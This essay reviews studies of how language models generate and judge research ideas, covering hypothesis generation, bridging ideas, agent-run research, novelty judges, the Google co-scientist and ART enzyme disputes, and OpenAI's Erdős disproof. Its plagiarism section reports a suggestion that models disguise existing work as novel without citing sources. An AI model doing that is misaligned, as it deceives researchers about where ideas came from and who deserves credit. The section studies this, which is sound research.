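Bao and colleagues improved the judgment of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, by training it on the scientists' ratings. Given two biology ideas, the trained model picked the one that the scientist had rated higher 62 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the measure. For comparison, two conference reviewers agree about which of two papers is better 61 percent of the time. Such a model could filter out some weak ideas with little compute, but it would probably also learn the raters' preference for ideas like their own.

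### Proposing links and denying them

In the same study, ordinary chat models tended to propose much the same hypotheses for a given paper. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, proposed a wider range. The data did not show whether that range was wider or narrower than people's.

Reasoning did little to increase how often models proposed null hypotheses, which state that two things are unrelated or that a treatment makes no difference. The scientists seldom proposed them, but every model did so even less often, including two research agents that could search the web.

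Bao and colleagues blame the training text, because journals publish few null results and failed experiments often go unreported. They also point out that a null hypothesis is worth stating only when people expect a link. For example, nobody would study whether shoe size is unrelated to Raynaud's syndrome. Swanson's paper gave researchers a reason to ask whether fish oil made a difference, and the trial found that it did not for patients with secondary Raynaud's. To propose a good null hypothesis, a model has to know what a field expects, which papers often leave unstated.

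The comparison is probably a little unfair to the models. Many of the scientists wrote up their hypotheses after seeing their data, so some may have proposed "no effect" because they had found none. The models saw only a puzzle, such as why group loans do better, which already implies that there is an effect.

Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share with no null claim in the abstract had been falling for years, but it rose after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The timing suggests a link, but authors may have used models only to polish their abstracts, and the models may have dropped the null results in the process. That would be bad for science, but it would not be evidence about where the hypotheses came from.

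### Rebuilding what researchers had read

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied what kind of ideas these were rather than how good they were. They took 11,683 papers, about half from the main machine-learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences.

They first reconstructed what the researchers behind each published paper had probably been reading. A model identified the paper's main idea and picked the earlier papers that had most directly shaped it. An earlier paper counted only if it had contributed something specific and the researchers would probably not have had the idea without it. The lists averaged about six papers. Each of nine models then read the titles and abstracts on a list and proposed one new idea, with a motivation and a method. The human idea for the same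 list was the published paper's main idea.

GPT-5.4-mini sorted all the ideas by motivation and by method, with seven kinds of each. The motivations included a contradiction, a missing explanation, a lack of evidence and a shortage of resources. An idea counted as a *bridging idea* if it was motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work. Two of the researchers checked 150 ideas by hand and mostly agreed with the labels.

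| | People | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging as motivation, all papers | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Machine learning only | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| *Nature Communications* only | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| Synthesis as method, all papers | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

To measure how narrow each source was, Chen and colleagues used normalized entropy. If a source has a share *p*<sub>*c*</sub> of its ideas in each of *k* kinds, then

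entropy = −(1 / log<sub>2</sub> *k*) × Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*<sub>*c*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*c*</sub>

Suppose there are four kinds of idea. A researcher whose ideas are spread evenly across all four has an entropy of 1, the maximum. If 70 percent of the ideas are of one kind and 10 percent are of each of the others, the entropy is 0.68. If all the ideas are of one kind, it is 0.

For motivations, people scored 0.93 and the models scored between 0.55 and 0.76. For methods, people scored 0.92 and the models scored between 0.72 and 0.88.

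Bridging accounts for nearly all of the models' narrowness in motivation. Bridging ideas make up 64.2 percent of the ideas from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 12.1 percent of human ideas. This 52.1-point excess equals the share of the model's ideas that would need a different label to match the human mix, so the model overproduces no other kind. The same is true of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to within a rounding error.

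The researchers also reduced each idea to one sentence and looked at its main verb. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34 percent of the ideas from two of the models and 2 percent of the human ideas. People were about ten times as likely to "replace" or "decouple" something. That usually means finding one part of an existing method that doesn't work and changing it, or separating two things that earlier researchers had treated as one.

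The two models' ideas for the same list were also more similar to each other (average cosine similarity of 0.83) than to the human idea (0.72 for one model and 0.78 for the other).

### Whether the list causes the bridging

One objection is that anyone given six papers and asked for one idea will try to connect them. The original prompt further encouraged this by describing the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas" and telling it to "synthesize the research gap".

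Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the whole exercise with more neutral verbs on two models. The share of bridging ideas fell from 49.7 to 44.9 percent for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2 to 54.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For a sample of 1,000 lists, they also had both models summarize the full text of the earlier papers and generate ideas from the summaries. Both models bridged more with this richer material than before.

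These tests show that the prompt's wording matters little, but both kept the list of papers. A stronger test would vary the number of papers, down to one or none. Some indirect evidence suggests that the list isn't the whole explanation. The models bridged far more often in machine learning than in the natural sciences, even though they received the same prompt and lists of similar length in both halves of the study. People's rates of bridging differed by only four points between the two halves.

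Selection could also explain part of the gap, because the human ideas had survived months of work and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. Suppose that half of researchers' first ideas are bridges too. Bridging ideas would then have to survive only about one-seventh as often as other ideas to make up 12.1 percent of published papers. That is possible, but selection alone seems unlikely to have so large an effect. The true difference is probably smaller than the table suggests, but still large.

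Models propose connecting separate lines of work several times as often as people do, so by this measure they are not limited by a shortage of connections.

Most of these connections are not remote, however. The papers on each list had all influenced the same later paper, so they were probably fairly close together already. In machine learning, a typical connection would join two methods for the same problem. The study therefore shows that models make many nearby connections, but not how often they would draw on a distant field without being told to.

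The quality of the bridges varied with the model. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 20.6 percent of Qwen3-8B's ideas as superficial combinations, but only 0.1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. It also rated Claude's ideas about as highly as the human ones for identifying a precise obstacle. If GPT-5.4-mini's judgments are reliable, stronger models make better bridges, and not many fewer of them.

Thinking for longer before answering did not broaden the ideas either. It raised the share of bridging ideas from 49.7 to 71.1 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2 to 59.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models are more varied, but they compared the content of hypotheses about a fixed puzzle, whereas Chen and colleagues counted kinds of idea. Two ideas that connect entirely different pairs of papers would both count as bridges.

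### When agents chose their own studies

A model with no list to work from may have a different habit. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which 936 AI agents did research for twelve weeks. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a company that runs a site for discussing papers, led the project. People at 35 laboratories supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, produced 936 studies with code and data, mostly experiments on small language models.

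The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means getting a model to learn new tasks without losing old skills. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on it with 166 papers from major conferences:

| | Conference papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

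This comparison exaggerates the gap, because conferences choose papers largely for being new and for beating earlier methods, while the agents' studies were not selected this way. But 20 percent is still low. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves.

This narrowness differs from the kind Chen and colleagues found. Agents that could run experiments mostly diagnosed problems, whereas models given a list of papers mostly proposed bridging ideas. The excess of bridging may therefore be partly due to the task, but both groups tended to settle on one kind of idea.

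Adding more agents does not necessarily make ideas more varied. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring, much as the ideas in Si and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment converged on two simple changes. Chains of citations among the agents' studies were no deeper than chance would produce, so the agents were not building much on one another's work.

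The agents reported null results surprisingly often. Only 22.6 percent of their studies supported the main hypothesis, and once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. This suggests that models can work with null results when the incentives are right, even if they seldom propose them unprompted. Of 552 abstracts with null results, however, 68 percent treated the failure to find an effect as proof that there was none.

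In a separate blind comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies against human preprints from the same months. On a ten-point scale, the agents' work scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigor and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. The novelty gap is also weak evidence, because all 21 text-only model judges the project tested failed a simple check involving text with scrambled words.

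Running code was a much better way to judge the work than reading about it. One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose reviewers read only the text. These reviewers caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those openly mentioned the limitation. A guest editor later turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. The major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, so an editor who rejected a study for every major criticism would have been wrong about half the time.

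## When an apparently new idea may already have been known

A language model has processed far more text than any reviewer has read, so it can reword an obscure paper and get a high score for novelty. The reviewers in the Stanford study could easily have missed such copies, because their job was to judge the ideas, not to look for their sources.

### Experts told to look for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 NLP experts the opposite instruction. The experts were to presume that each AI-written document was plagiarized and to find what it had copied. They examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of these with the Stanford team's own program, on topics the experts knew well. Another four were examples that the Stanford team had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers. The experts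 scored each document for similarity to earlier work:

| Score | Meaning | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches existing methods in one or two papers, part for part | 9 |
| 4 | Much of the method mixes two or three earlier works | 9 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match | 16 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and emailed the researchers who wrote the suspected sources to ask whether they agreed. Those researchers confirmed 12 cases, or 24 percent of the documents. The share was 36 percent when Gupta and Pruthi included cases where they couldn't reach the researchers.

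One confirmed case was a Stanford example called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Each part of its method matched a part of a 2023 paper on measuring how confident a model is in its answers. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" appeared as a "resonance graph".

Copying was more common among the examples that research teams had chosen to showcase, with five of the 14 confirmed as cases, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals. The numbers are small, but the difference may arise because published methods are usually sound, so anyone who selects the most convincing ideas will tend to select copies.

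"Plagiarism" may be the wrong word for some of these cases, because a close match doesn't show whether the model remembered the paper, took the method from papers the program had put in its prompt, or worked it out independently. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work, but it could also have invented new names simply because the program had asked for something novel.

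### What the rate would be for people

Gupta and Pruthi did not have anyone search human proposals in the same way, so we can't tell from their study whether models borrow more than people do. Researchers also reinvent one another's methods, and many honest papers combine two or three earlier ones. But people usually cite those earlier papers, while the AI-written documents did not acknowledge their sources. A rate of 5 or 10 percent for human proposals would not be surprising.

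With 12 cases in 50 documents, the true rate for the models could plausibly be from 14 to 37 percent. If the experts had also searched 50 human proposals and found five borrowed ones, the difference could still have been due to chance.

The instruction to presume plagiarism may have raised the scores. In four cases, the supposed source's own authors lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and surely missed some sources. A fair comparison would mix human and model proposals, hide which were which, and give the experts the same number of hours to check each one.

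### Why automatic checks miss the source

Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and asked two models to catch the plagiarism:

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

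GPT-4o had written the disguised versions, which may explain its lead. Both models could usually recognize a copy when given the original, so the hard part was finding the original. OpenScholar, an AI tool for searching the literature, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 disguised papers that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

Real cases are probably even harder to detect. The Stanford program's filter searched for similar papers and discarded the roughly 1 percent of proposals that were too close to one. Yet of the 40 documents from that program, the source papers' authors confirmed five as direct copies. Even if every proposal the filter discarded was a direct copy, it caught fewer than one in ten direct copies.

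### Google's co-scientist and the phage tails

In 2025, a biological question seemed to avoid this problem because its answer was unpublished. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study stretches of bacterial DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs. These spread by hijacking phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* explains that the islands can make a virus's head but not the tail, which injects the DNA into a new cell. Nobody understood how the islands spread between bacterial species.

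Penadés and Costa's experiments had shown that the islands take tails from several kinds of phage and so can enter several kinds of bacteria. The team had held back the result because of a pending patent, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). They gave Google's AI co-scientist their research question, the introduction to their paper and its reference list. The co-scientist is a group of agents based on the Gemini model. Some agents propose ideas from the literature, others criticize them, and another ranks them in a tournament, according to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*.

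The top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's unpublished answer. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the team's own account, also reports that some of the other four leading hypotheses led to new lines of research in their laboratories.

Critics replied that the system had received most of the answer. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) quotes the writer David Gerard, who said that Google's system had been fed the team's previous paper "with the Answer In It". That paper, from 2023, described how the islands take phage tails. The researchers then thought an island could use only tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell.

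Gerard's criticism is mostly right, but the paper didn't contain the last step. Penadés has said that all the pieces were already in print separately and that the system put them together. That sounds like Swanson's "undiscovered public knowledge", except that Swanson had to find his second literature, while the co-scientist began with a focused question and a list of relevant papers. The remaining step was fairly short. The system may have succeeded because it overlooked the supposed limit on where tails could come from, which would reflect an outsider's useful ignorance rather than insight.

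Headlines such as Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* also compare different kinds of work. The researchers had suspected that the islands took tails from other phages and then confirmed it by experiment, while the system only produced a hypothesis. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons she wasn't surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, but she called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

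### The enzyme system that other biologists knew

In September 2026 a similar dispute arose over a discovery in raw DNA. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Its central enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. A partner gene and a row of evenly spaced repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene. CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, was also first noticed as an odd run of repeats. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

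Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that Anthropic's scientists asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked for 21.5 hours, over 949 sessions, without human input. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. ART came from a side investigation, when an agent reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

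ART is therefore more an example of noticing an anomaly than of remote association. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they miss oddities that nobody listed. Human experts can catch these, but they can't read billions of sequences.

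Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had worked on the same enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim of discovery. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that the team had been sharing its research with Claude.

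Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) collects both sides' statements from several news outlets. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" because they occur in unusually large phages called jumbo phages. He said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team told Claude. Another bioengineer, Seth Shipman, said, "Many of us know about these systems."

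Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Anthropic had already acknowledged that earlier studies identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene.

Mestre's team could have known about the repeats first, and Claude could still have found them independently. The session records support independent discovery, since they show an agent noticing the repeats in the DNA and then investigating them. But the records can't rule out that something in training made the agent more likely to look there, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. If several laboratories had already noticed the repeats, the pattern must be fairly easy to spot for anyone who looks at the right stretch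 of DNA. Claude would then have had little need to copy, but finding the repeats would also have taken less insight.

Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. According to Hunt, he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Scientists did choose the enzyme family, and after the initial search they directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

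*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a different complaint, made in a widely shared post, that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. Anthropic's scientists found that the phage makes short RNAs from the repeats, but they haven't shown that the enzyme is active. ART may prove important or be one of many biological curiosities.

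### Asking a model whether an idea is new

Searching for prior work by hand is slow, so many systems that generate ideas use a language model to judge whether the ideas are new. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these judgments are. They began with papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract the passages where reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality.

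*Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, a summary from the Allen Institute for AI, where several of the researchers work, gives the size of each group. The 154 high-novelty ideas came from accepted papers rated in the top tenth of their area, where most reviewers had praised the originality and none had disputed it. The 145 low-novelty ideas came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth, where most reviewers had disputed the originality and none had praised it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote another 154 ideas, given only the name of a research area.

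The researchers assumed that each of Claude's ideas was less novel than the high-novelty human idea they paired it with. To check, they gave 30 pairs to a computer science professor, including 25 that their best model judge had got wrong. The professor preferred the human idea every time.

Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then chose the more novel idea in each pair. Each model judged each pair six times, three times with the ideas in each order, and the idea it chose more often counted as its answer. An even split counted as a failure.

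The wording of the question greatly affected the verdicts. In one prompt, the researchers told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. In another, they asked only which idea was novel. On pairs with a model-written idea, leaving out the sentence about reviewers reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8 percent of pairs. Mistakes in the researchers' labels can't explain these changes, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. Differences in writing style don't explain them either, since the verdicts became less stable when the researchers rewrote all the ideas in one format.

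The sentence states that there is a clear winner, which should discourage ties, and instructs the judge to predict what reviewers thought instead of giving its own opinion. This may account for part of the change. But designers of these systems could reasonably choose either prompt, and they would get very different results.

Testing a judge on human papers doesn't reveal the problem. On pairs of human ideas, the same change moved Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7, so GPT-5.4 looked like the steadier judge. When Sternlicht and colleagues used the judges to compare stronger and weaker idea generators, changing the prompt moved the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 points. Some published claims that a new system produces more novel ideas may therefore depend on how the judge's prompt was worded.

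Giving the judges five abstracts of related papers helped only some of them. The researchers examined ten cases in which the abstracts turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had rated an idea combining two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had. When given a separate paper on each concept, it rejected the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". A judge that applied this reasoning would have rejected Swanson's hypothesis when given one paper on fish oil and another on Raynaud's, so it would tend to filter out remote associations.

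More expensive judges did no better. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent with unlimited web search cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 but scored 11 points lower on a 100-point measure of accuracy. Two systems that other researchers had built to assess novelty scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest simple prompt.

However, the benchmark treats reviewers' novelty ratings as correct, so it tests whether models can predict those ratings. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found close sources for ideas that reviewers had accepted as new, and the same kind of search might find them for some of the 154 high-novelty papers. If so, a judge that correctly rated one of these papers as less novel because it knew an obscure source would be marked wrong.

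### Separating retrieval, recombination and a new connection

An idea is a *retrieval* if an earlier source already contains it. It is a *recombination* if a source or the prompt had already brought its main parts together and the model took a further step. It is a *new connection* if the model brought the parts together itself and nobody had done so before. In practice, four kinds of evidence would help to distinguish these:

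1. **The parts of the idea.** Experts should look separately at the problem, the method and the claim that the method suits the problem. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) already scores the novelty of problems and methods separately, but this isn't quite enough. Raynaud's was an old problem and fish oil an old remedy, and only the link between them was new.
2. **A hostile search.** Experts should spend a fixed number of hours trying to find the idea in earlier work, without knowing whether a person or a model proposed it. They should also ask specialists about unpublished work, since no search of the literature would have found Mestre's.
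3. **A record of what the model could read.** This includes the prompt, any papers it retrieved, the date its training data ended and, ideally, an outside audit of that data. For ART, an auditor could search the training data for "jumbotron".
4. **Repeated runs without the suspected source.** If the source was in the prompt, researchers can remove it. If the model may have learned it in training, they need a model whose training ended before the source existed.

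For the phage case, researchers could run the co-scientist 100 times with the 2023 paper and 100 times without it, using a model that had never seen it. If the right answer ranked first in 30 runs with the paper and two without it, the paper would have supplied most of the idea. The researchers should remove only sources that bring the parts of the idea together and keep those that cover each part separately. Swanson, for example, needed papers on fish oil to make his connection. A connection can also be new even if its tool has been used in similar ways before, as with the number theory used to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

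A search that finds nothing is only as convincing as the search is good. If a fraction *p* of ideas have an earlier source, and a search finds an existing source with probability *s*, then after a failed search

chance that a source exists = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

Suppose that a quarter of a system's ideas have a source. If a search that finds half of all sources finds none for a particular idea, the chance that the idea has one falls from 25 to 14 percent. With a search that finds nine in ten, the chance falls to 3 percent. With an automatic filter that catches one in ten, it falls only to 23 percent.

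## The 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture

A result about a famous mathematical conjecture is much less uncertain than the phage and enzyme cases, because experts can check whether a proof is correct and would probably have heard of an earlier one. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns points in the plane, but the disproof uses algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers.

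### Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because each inner point has four neighbours at distance 1 and counting neighbours counts each pair twice.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until longer, diagonal steps had length 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step of *a* squares across and *b* squares up has squared length *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>, measured in grid squares. Since 65 = 1<sup>2</sup> + 8<sup>2</sup> = 4<sup>2</sup> + 7<sup>2</sup>, the steps (1, 8) and (4, 7) are equally long. Swapping the numbers in each pair and changing their signs gives 16 steps of this length. If the grid spacing is 1/√65, each point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours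 one unit away.

Points near the edge have fewer neighbours, because some of the steps lead off the grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* notes that in a 16-by-16 grid, 65 gives 912 pairs. The number 25 gives 976, even though each inner point has only 12 neighbours, because its steps are shorter. In a large enough grid, 65 gives more pairs than 25, and 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 gives even more, with 32 neighbours for each inner point. Each extra prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours but also lengthens the steps, so it needs a much bigger grid.

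With the best choice of primes, the grid has at least *n*<sup>1 + *c*/log log *n*</sup> pairs for some constant *c*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero very slowly as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> once *n* is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is much higher, roughly *n*<sup>4/3</sup>. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

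### Why larger number systems give more pairs

The new construction extends what makes 65 work so well. The point *a* across and *b* up corresponds to the Gaussian integer *a* + *bi*, where *i*<sup>2</sup> = −1. Multiplying *a* + *bi* by its mirror image, *a* − *bi*, gives *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>, the square of the point's distance from the origin.

Some ordinary primes factor into two conjugate Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a step with squared length 65, such as (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* or (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. Rotating each of the four possible products by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° gives all 16 steps. With *t* different primes of this kind, there are 4 × 2<sup>*t*</sup> steps.

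In a larger number system, a prime can split into more factors, which gives more choices. One such system contains the numbers *a* + *bi* + *c*√3 + *di*√3. The Gaussian integers have degree 2, but this system has degree 4 because four whole numbers specify each member. Here 13 splits into four factors, which form two mirror pairs. In a system of degree *D*, a suitable prime splits into *D*/2 mirror pairs, so *t* such primes give 2<sup>*Dt*/2</sup> combinations.

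A larger system also needs more points. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. If the primes are all about as large as some number *T*, then

number of points *n* ≈ *T*<sup>*Dt*/2</sup>

neighbours of each point ≈ 2<sup>*Dt*/2</sup> = *n*<sup>log 2 / log *T*</sup>

The degree cancels out of the last exponent, which depends only on the size of the primes. With a fixed number system, the only way to get more points is to use more primes. These get larger, so the exponent falls toward zero and the result is no better than Erdős's. But if the degree grows instead, the construction can reuse the same few primes in every system, which keeps *T*, and therefore the exponent, fixed.

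Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, uses a simpler example to show how a constant advantage in each dimension becomes an advantage in the exponent. Adding pairs from the set 0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14 gives 26 different sums, and subtracting them gives 25 different differences. If we take all lists of *d* numbers from this set and add or subtract them entry by entry, there are 26<sup>*d*</sup> sums and 25<sup>*d*</sup> differences. The number of sums is therefore the number of differences raised to the power of about 1.012, however large *d* is.

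### Paying for the extra dimensions

Tao's estimate leaves out three costs, and most of the proof consists of showing that they are small enough.

The points must lie in the plane, although a system of degree *D* naturally forms a grid in *D* dimensions. Each number in the system has *D*/2 positions in the plane. In the example with √3, one comes from using √3 and the other from using −√3. The construction keeps the numbers whose positions all lie within a fixed radius, then plots one position for each. Each step is the ratio of a number to its mirror image, which has length 1 in every position. Taking a step therefore moves all of a number's positions by a distance of 1, so when the radius is large, most steps stay within it.

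The next cost arises because numbers in large systems often don't factor in a unique way. Mathematicians repair this with *ideals*, which act as stand-ins for missing factors, but a product of ideals may not correspond to any actual number. Ideals fall into classes, though, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class always does correspond to a number. So the proof sorts all the combinations of factors by class and keeps the fullest class. If there are at most *H*<sup>*D*/2</sup> classes, the number of steps left is at least

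2<sup>*Dt*/2</sup> / *H*<sup>*D*/2</sup> = (2<sup>*t*</sup>/*H*)<sup>*D*/2</sup>

This grows with the degree as long as 2<sup>*t*</sup> is larger than *H*. If *H* were 1,000, ten primes would be just enough.

The last step is to show that there are infinitely many suitable number systems, with the same primes splitting in every one and *H* staying fixed. The right tool dates from 1964, when Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich built *towers* of number systems, each containing the one before, whose degree grows without limit while quantities such as *H* stay bounded. A tower's symmetries form a group, which mathematicians describe by listing generators and the relations between them. If the group has *d* generators and no more than *d*<sup>2</sup>/4 relations, it is infinite, so the tower never ends.

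Forcing a prime to split all the way up the tower adds relations, and the proof works only if there are few enough of them. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give an example with five generators and at most six relations, one of which forces the prime 101 to split. The tower is infinite because six is just below 5<sup>2</sup>/4 = 6.25.

The model proved that some exponent above 1 works but didn't calculate one. Alon and colleagues, nine mathematicians whom OpenAI had shown the result, found a shorter proof with an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised the exponent to 1.014 by tightening every step. By July the record was about 1.036, according to Tao.

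The new arrangements have more unit distances than a grid only when the number of points is enormous. Understanding AI built a small arrangement in a similar way, with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while an ordinary grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. If Erdős's constant *c* is log 2, about the best his grid allows, and we ignore smaller terms, the exponent of 1.014 overtakes the grid only when *n* has around 10<sup>21</sup> digits, so nobody could have found the counterexample by drawing points or searching small cases with a computer.

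### How the model reached the idea

OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* prints the prompt, which another AI had written. The prompt stated the problem, asked for either a proof or a disproof, and said that partial progress wouldn't count. It didn't mention number systems or say which answer mathematicians expected. An automated grader judged the solution correct before any person examined it.

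OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* shows roughly how the model reached the disproof. It is a summary, so the wording and perhaps the order differ from the original reasoning. The model began with simpler constructions, such as adding up arbitrary steps of length 1, which gives only about *n* log *n* unit-distance pairs. It also considered ways to prove the conjecture but kept concluding that known methods were too weak.

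Fairly early on, the model noted that the points in a best arrangement can always have algebraic coordinates, possibly of enormous degree. That had seemed to make a proof harder, but it might make a counterexample easier to find. The summary then reads, "Number fields deserve a closer look" (number fields are the number systems that contain such coordinates). The model went back and forth for many pages between ideas from elliptic curves, finite fields and the theory of rigid frameworks. At one point it concluded that raising the degree wouldn't help, because the gain and the loss would cancel.

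In the crucial passage, which begins "Suppose optimistically", the model posited a family of ever larger number systems in which one fixed prime always splits into convenient factors, and worked out that such a family would disprove Erdős's conjecture. It then considered whether such a family existed and brought up the towers. Its first estimate was too high, because with a prime as small as 5 it would have exceeded the proven limit of *n*<sup>4/3</sup>. The model concluded that it had left out something that would lower the estimate.

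The model still had to choose the number system before the primes. If it picked the primes first and then looked for a system in which they split, *H* grew too fast. Choosing the system first could make the primes very large, but that only left the final exponent very close to 1, and any exponent above 1 was enough to disprove the conjecture.

The prompt supplied only one of the two fields, so the model had to find the other itself, but most of its later reasoning went into relating them. It could select among its ideas quickly because a rough count showed whether a construction might beat Erdős's grid, whereas Swanson had no such test for his fish oil hypothesis.

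### How often it works

OpenAI later charted how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. According to Understanding AI's reading of the chart, the internal model succeeded about half the time when given the most computation. If separate runs are independent, five of them would produce at least one solution 97 percent of the time. The model can therefore make this connection fairly reliably with enough computation, so the discovery was not a rare accident.

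Understanding AI also reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, soon got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. It doesn't say what the hint was. A suggestion to look for a counterexample would have left nearly all the work to the model, but a mention of towers would have revealed the association.

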